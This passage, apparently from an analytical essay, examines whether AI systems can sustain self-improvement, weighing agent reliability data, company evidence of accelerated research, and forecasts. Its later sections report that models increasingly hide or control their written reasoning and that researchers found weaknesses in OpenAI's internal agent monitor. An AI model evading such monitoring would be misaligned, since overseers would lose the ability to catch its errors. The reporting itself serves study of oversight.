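The fit uses whether each attempt succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the falling failure rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. The result may therefore be weaker evidence than Hamilton suggests that agents become more reliable the longer they go without failing.

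A mixture of easy and hard tasks would also make an agent's failure rate appear to fall on longer tasks, even if the agent never got better at recovering from mistakes. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 64 hours on the easy half of its tasks and 4 hours on the hard half. It would succeed on about 50% of all 12-hour tasks. An agent with the same success rate at 12 hours but a constant failure rate would succeed on 2.5% of 64-hour tasks, but this one would succeed on 25%, nearly all of them easy. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

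The 99% figures are the least certain. Hamilton compared his curve with METR's on 14 language models, and each curve fit seven of them better. But the curves diverge at high success rates. Ord notes that Hamilton's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one METR's curve implies, and he calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that researchers would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

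### What this implies for unattended redesign

A redesign might take an engineer 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at it about once in a thousand attempts if its failure rate were constant, and about once in 32 with Hamilton's κ of 0.7. At either rate, a company could not hand over the job and trust the result. But an agent that succeeded once in 32 attempts might still be useful if the company could afford that many attempts and recognise the good one.

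Splitting the job up changes the picture, provided someone or something checks the pieces. Take ten redesigns of 5.2 hours each:

| Ten redesigns of 5.2 hours | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Each one succeeds | 80% | 73% |
| All ten succeed with no checks | 11% | 4% |
| Attempts needed with a perfect check after each | 12.5 | 13.7 |

Without checks, the chain will probably fail under either model. With a perfect check and a fresh attempt after each failure, the agent does only 25% to 37% more work than if it never failed, so the choice of model hardly matters. Both figures assume that a second attempt is independent of the first, which is too optimistic.

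Over six months at OpenAI, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Success rates that include such help overstate what the agents could do alone.

### Whether reliability keeps pace

For a long time the 50% and 80% horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in METR's 2025 data. Ord points out in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025, Forethought edition) that all the horizons can grow by the same factor only if the failure rate falls by that factor throughout the task.

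More recently, the 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures of 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5. It therefore grew 1.7-fold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, while the 50% horizon grew 2.3-fold. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* saw the same pattern in early 2026, when the 80% horizon seemed to have returned to its older, slower trend. One of them said that some METR staff attributed the recent jump in the 50% horizon partly to noise.

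Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may come from how METR fits its curve. A few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR (2026) reports that reasonable alternative modelling choices cut recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both maximum changes applied to GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be over half of its 50% horizon instead of less than a fifth. METR still describes the trends in the two horizons as very similar.

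The 50% horizon is the better guide when failures are easy to spot, because a company can discard them and try again. Horizons at higher success rates matter when a failure is very harmful or hard to notice, like the ruinous flaws in the earlier arithmetic. If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in a little under two years on Ord's model, or in about two years and seven months with a κ of 0.7.

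### What halving an error rate is worth

Ed Felten doubts that ever-lower error rates lead to an explosion. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he considers tasks such as image recognition, where a right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. If the error rate is e, the average value of an answer is

R − e(R − W)

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10% adds a tenth of the difference between R and W. Halving it again, to 5%, adds only a twentieth, and each further halving adds half as much as the one before. AI adds no value until it makes fewer errors than people do. Its value then jumps and soon levels off, so the graph looks like a single step when zoomed out.

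This works well for separate decisions that each have their own payoff, but badly for long chains of steps, where the same halving of the error rate can make previously hopeless jobs feasible. A job of 100 unchecked steps succeeds 8% of the time with an error rate of 2.5% per step, 28% with 1.25% and 53% with 0.625%, so the second halving raises the success rate more than the first. The benefit for any one job eventually levels off, as Felten says, but by then longer jobs have become feasible. He allows for something like this when he notes that doing one task better may make other tasks more effective.

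In a redesign loop, W also depends on the acceptance test. Halving the rate of errors that the test catches within minutes saves little. But it would be worth halving the rate of errors that pass the test and damage several generations, even if that rate were already very low.

### Tests on real work

METR's original tasks are tidier than most work. METR points out that most jobs involve working with other people and have results that no algorithm can score. In its first study of time horizons, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically.

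METR found similar exponential growth in agents' horizons in other fields, but some of those horizons were longer and others shorter. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A redesign combines several kinds of work, so an agent's horizon on the kind it does worst may matter more than its horizon on code.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on agents in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), without human help the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

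Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. When he compares the same models, the ratio falls to 33.

An agent with a 12-minute horizon at 80% could still succeed on nearly 50% of tasks of two to four hours if the work is very uneven, as the two kinds of task in Udinmwen's report suggest. The 80% figure is also sensitive to requests that nobody could fulfil. If a tenth of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations, not METR measurements. The exact ratio in his comparison therefore means little, but the comparison is still good evidence that benchmark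 horizons overstate reliability on real work.

### Retries, reviewers and missing scores

These success rates are for single attempts, but a company can run an agent many times on the same task. In METR's tests on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each mixed task, five attempts raise the share of tasks it completes at least once from 50% to about 66%. The share would rise to 97% if it had an even chance on every task and the attempts were independent.

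More attempts therefore help little with tasks an agent always fails. This is a serious limit if a redesign depends on one of those tasks, but less so if the company has many possible improvements to choose from, because the agent can skip the ones it can't make.

The scores also don't measure what a group of agents could do if some reviewed the others' work. METR's human professionals failed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, yet people build reliable software by reviewing and testing one another's work. AI reviewers would help in the same way to the extent that their mistakes differ from those of the agent whose work they review.

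Retries and reviews both require a way to tell good work from bad, and automatic scores can be misleading. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the recent agents' fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The tests' false-accept rate, which is the share of bad fixes they pass, can't be calculated from this finding alone, because it also depends on how many bad fixes the tests rejected. Maintainers may also reject a working fix because it is badly written. Even so, a self-improvement loop that kept every passing fix would soon accumulate code that its maintainers didn't want.

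In its November 2026 update, METR added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evaluation task is directly relevant to the cascade because an evaluation of an AI system is an acceptance test. If models can't design good evaluations, people will have to keep designing them, however reliable the models become at writing code. Models are getting better at this too. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier.

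## What has been observed inside AI companies

AI companies already use error-prone models to help build the next ones, while people set the goals and check the results. If the models' mistakes outweighed their help, progress at these companies should have slowed down or stayed the same. The evidence suggests it has sped up. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which decided how much of it outsiders could see.

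### Anthropic's own figures

The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The amount of code each engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024, before the eightfold rise described earlier. Favaro and Clark warn that the rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

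Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times as much code speeds up research as a whole. If the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every economic model he tried gives a speed-up of more than two from coding agents alone. In one simple model, research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives 2.8 times the output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is doubtful. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup, which add many lines of code but may do less for research.

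Staff estimates are higher. The fourfold gain mentioned earlier was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to having no AI. Favaro and Clark expect that the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if taken literally, the number means AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

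Failure rates bear more directly on the error-rate objection. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026, so its failure rate fell by about two thirds. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic thinks this would normally have taken two to three days.

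A Claude model classified the sessions, counting as successes only those in which the user didn't have to correct the agent. It could have missed errors that the user also missed. The mix of tasks also changes from month to month. Even so, a fall this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that capable general models stay as fragile as their predecessors.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same small research engineering task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, and that nobody should expect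 real training runs to speed up as much.

An experiment on similar work found a smaller number, because it measured the time people save. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, and it compared two models, so the gain over working without AI would presumably be larger. Random assignment still makes it better evidence than asking people how productive they feel.

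### Choosing what to do next

Somebody else had set the goal for all of these tasks. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents more freedom to research the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Performance had a known lower limit (the weak supervisor by itself) and a known upper limit (the strong model trained on correct answers). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute.

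However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents scored very well, but the score was an imperfect guide to what Anthropic wanted. A cascade would face the same risk each time it tested a training idea on a small model.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude can tell where an investigation should go next. Its staff found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestions better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. But these were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice was strong,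 the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

An AI system that took over these decisions would therefore avoid some of the detours human researchers take, but it would take many that they would not. Favaro and Clark accept that large gaps in judgement remain, but argue that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude now does this well. They add that a researcher who only sets directions can oversee far more work than before.

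### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies have described models that improve the systems they run on. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6. The model launched and monitored the training of a "speculator", a small model that drafts the next few tokens for a large model to check. This made token generation more than 15% more efficient. It is a small but real example of AI self-improvement, since more efficient generation means more AI labour from the same chips. Drafting tokens also tolerates errors well, because the large model rejects incorrect drafts.

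Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve made an important matrix calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about 5% of training time. In many announcements of this kind, a large improvement to one component produces only a modest improvement in the whole system.

OpenAI's data on its own research, described earlier, show that agents often fail or need human help on tasks that take a person a few hours. The agents can still be very useful to a company, as long as its staff notice the failures. The data don't show how much the agents speed up OpenAI's research.

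### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, the public had depended mainly on AI companies for this kind of information (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic then let METR examine its research from the inside. METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

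METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising.

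METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, that would mean it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help, and that AI multiplied that speed by about 1.6. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

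This evidence has two important limits. The index measures well-specified tasks, where AI does best, and METR is unsure how closely the index tracks wider ability. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy, and Kinniment and colleagues report the same problem with METR's own tests of research ability.

The second limit is secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and its reason for doing so was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore criticise the 1.9 figure,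 but the 80% figure is largely a judgement they have to take on trust.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the document's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

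### Other explanations for the acceleration

Several people have suggested that something other than AI doing the research could have caused the break in the trend. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in a thread of short posts (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models went through a similar twofold acceleration in mid-to-late 2024. Companies were then starting to train models to reason at length before answering, and coding agents were still too weak to be the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise attributes an acceleration in three of four capability measures to reasoning models.

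Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024. Their pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks whether this was because Anthropic made the same change in training methods a year later. If coding agents were the main cause, one would expect OpenAI, which also uses them, to have sped up a second time. In nostalgebraist's reading of the public data, each company has sped up only once.

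This explanation is partly compatible with METR's. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, and its attribution of 80% to AI applies only to the present. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. The effect of a one-off improvement in training should fade once Anthropic has exploited it, whereas the effect of AI assistance should grow as the models improve. A second break in OpenAI's trend would also support the AI assistance explanation.

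The size of the models may also explain some of the rise. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belongs to a new and larger class of model than Opus. If so, progress could slow again once model size returns to its trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had a Claude model redraw METR's graph in several ways, and found that a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no acceleration afterwards, but its data are too sparse to rule out a jump combined with acceleration.

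Most of these explanations would reduce AI's share of the credit without removing it. They also don't contradict the main observation that Anthropic has given most of its coding to agents that still make mistakes and that its progress has not slowed.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the hidden evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. Her argument has three steps:

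1. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply the whole acceleration. Suppose each used to supply half. To double the total, software has to go from 0.5 to 1.5, which is a threefold rise. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows as the square root of labour. Doubling or tripling it with the same experiments takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
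3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates that it is now about tenfold.

A tenfold speed-up means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. This helps more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people in a large team duplicate one another's work and wait for one another to finish. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

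Her reasoning is sound, but squaring makes the answer very sensitive to the starting figure. The table applies the first two steps to METR's estimates, again assuming that compute previously supplied half of all progress. In the last column, causes other than AI account for a fifth of the acceleration.

| Pace compared with before | Researcher speed-up if AI caused all of it | If AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
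| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 7.8 times | 4.2 times |
| 2.9 times (top of the range) | 23 times | 7.4 times |

The equal weighting of labour and experiments is also a guess. Using the main estimate, and assuming AI is responsible for 80%, the speed-up is about 3 if labour matters somewhat more (an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5) and about 11 if it matters less (0.3). These figures leave out the third step, which would raise all of them, and speed-ups of 4 and 10 are both possible.

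Cotra then considers what would happen if the acceleration fed on itself. What she calls the "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. But by her own method, if compute kept growing at its old rate, a second doubling of the pace would require speeding up researchers 49-fold, compared with 9-fold for the first. A third doubling would require a 225-fold speed-up, even before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

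The self-reported speed-up rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in early November, but the first figure came from a poll and the second from informal reports, so they may not be comparable. If they are, and the speed-up kept growing this fast, it would reach 49 in about ten months, bringing roughly two and a half years' worth of progress at the old rate in that time. The index shows little sign of compounding so far. Nostalgebraist describes Anthropic's scores since the break as following a roughly straight line, steeper than before, whereas a self-reinforcing process should make the line bend upwards. A year of data is too short to tell a straight line from a curve reliably.

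Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR sees no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that conclusion. Naam based his estimate that the loop is several times too weak to sustain itself on public data from before METR's assessment. If AI makes researchers at least four times faster, the loop is closer to the threshold for sustaining itself than he thought, but METR's data don't show which side of it Anthropic is on.

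### Looking for faster discovery in public

If AI were speeding up research this much, discoveries elsewhere should be coming faster too. In August 2026, METR looked for changes around January 2026 in every public record of discoveries it could find.

The change was sharpest in computer security. Developers disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in the data-transfer tool cURL in all of 2025, and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit grew much more slowly, so many of the newly found vulnerabilities may matter less. METR also saw some acceleration in mathematics, and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October have made it much clearer.

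METR tracked seven long-running efforts in optimisation, the field most like redesigning an AI system, and found no clear acceleration. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year, and its developers credited a language model with only one change, which increased its speed by 0.6%. METR found these results puzzling because researchers had reported AI systems beating the best known results on every optimisation problem they tried.

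The record has changed in at least one of the seven since then. Since 2010, mathematicians had lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices, by about 0.002. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowered it by another 0.12, to 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Theoretical methods of this kind have usually been faster only for matrices far larger than anyone uses, so this one may not speed up training.

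METR offers several possible reasons why the fields differ. People may have spent more money on AI for finding security flaws, or optimisation may be harder for language models. AI companies may also be keeping their discoveries secret, which is plausible for anything that makes training cheaper. Anthropic even limits how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with building advanced language models. The lack of visible acceleration in August is therefore only weak evidence against acceleration inside the companies. It does count against the idea that anyone with a coding agent can speed up any optimisation problem, because these contests were open to everyone.

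### What the errors cost

None of the companies has published what share of its research time and compute goes into checking and redoing AI's work. That figure would be the most direct test of the error-rate objection, but only partial evidence is available.

Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code would need the whole working day to review eight times as much with the same care. People can review faster, review less thoroughly or leave the job to AI, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged.

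Anthropic tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found it would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. The existing checks had missed those bugs, so the reviewer adds protection. But people wrote much of the code behind those incidents, while Claude now writes most of the new code, and a Claude reviewer may share blind spots with a Claude author. Favaro and Clark also don't report how often the reviewer rejects good code.

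Code quality has improved from a low base. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), agents' code often passed all automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. By March 2026, as the section on long tasks described, maintainers would have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The two results come from different tasks, so they don't measure a rate of improvement. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026.

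METR's measurement is useful even without a breakdown of the losses from errors, because the 1.9 figure already accounts for failed experiments, bad code and hours of review. Errors may have slowed Anthropic's work a great deal, but evidently by less than AI sped it up.

In the growth models, the most important factor is whether this cost rises with capability, which we can't tell from a single year's total. A growing queue of code for people to review is a sign that it does, though falling rates of human correction are evidence against it. METR may have seen better evidence, since Anthropic withheld details of bottlenecks from the public.

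### Whether people still understand the systems

Good's argument ends with machines that humans can no longer understand. In one sense such machines already exist, because nobody has been able to read a large model's weights and fully explain how it works. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, gave up full explanation as its main focus and turned to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Jack Lindsey explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

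Until now, people have also been able to read much of a model's reasoning, because models wrote it out. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this is becoming less dependable. Leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better able to control what their reasoning shows when asked to.

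One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bot Mutiny reports that, in a three-week exercise inside OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems.

AI systems can keep improving themselves without anyone understanding the results, because a company can measure a new model's speed or test scores without knowing how it works. But poor understanding makes the most dangerous errors harder to find. Tests catch the failures that somebody thought to test for, while reading a system's reasoning might reveal a flaw that does no visible harm for several generations. Progress could therefore keep accelerating while the checks on it weakened.

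### Forecasts of automated research

In May 2026, Jack Clark put the chance of recursive self-improvement by the end of 2028 at 60%. This is a bold forecast if he meant the fully autonomous kind that he and Favaro described a month later. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a bolder one by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that automation could be nearly complete by the end of that year.

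METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Some forecasters seem to have read the questions differently, even though METR had worked with other experts to word them precisely.

Recent forecasts have mostly been too cautious. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted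 a score of 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

On that record, Clark's 60% deserves a small discount because he helps run an AI company, and an outsider's confident "not before 2035" deserves a larger one. But Todd was scoring things like benchmark results and revenue, and full automation also requires AI to choose research directions well. In the best published measurement of that ability, Claude still does worse than a good researcher's good decisions about four times out of five.
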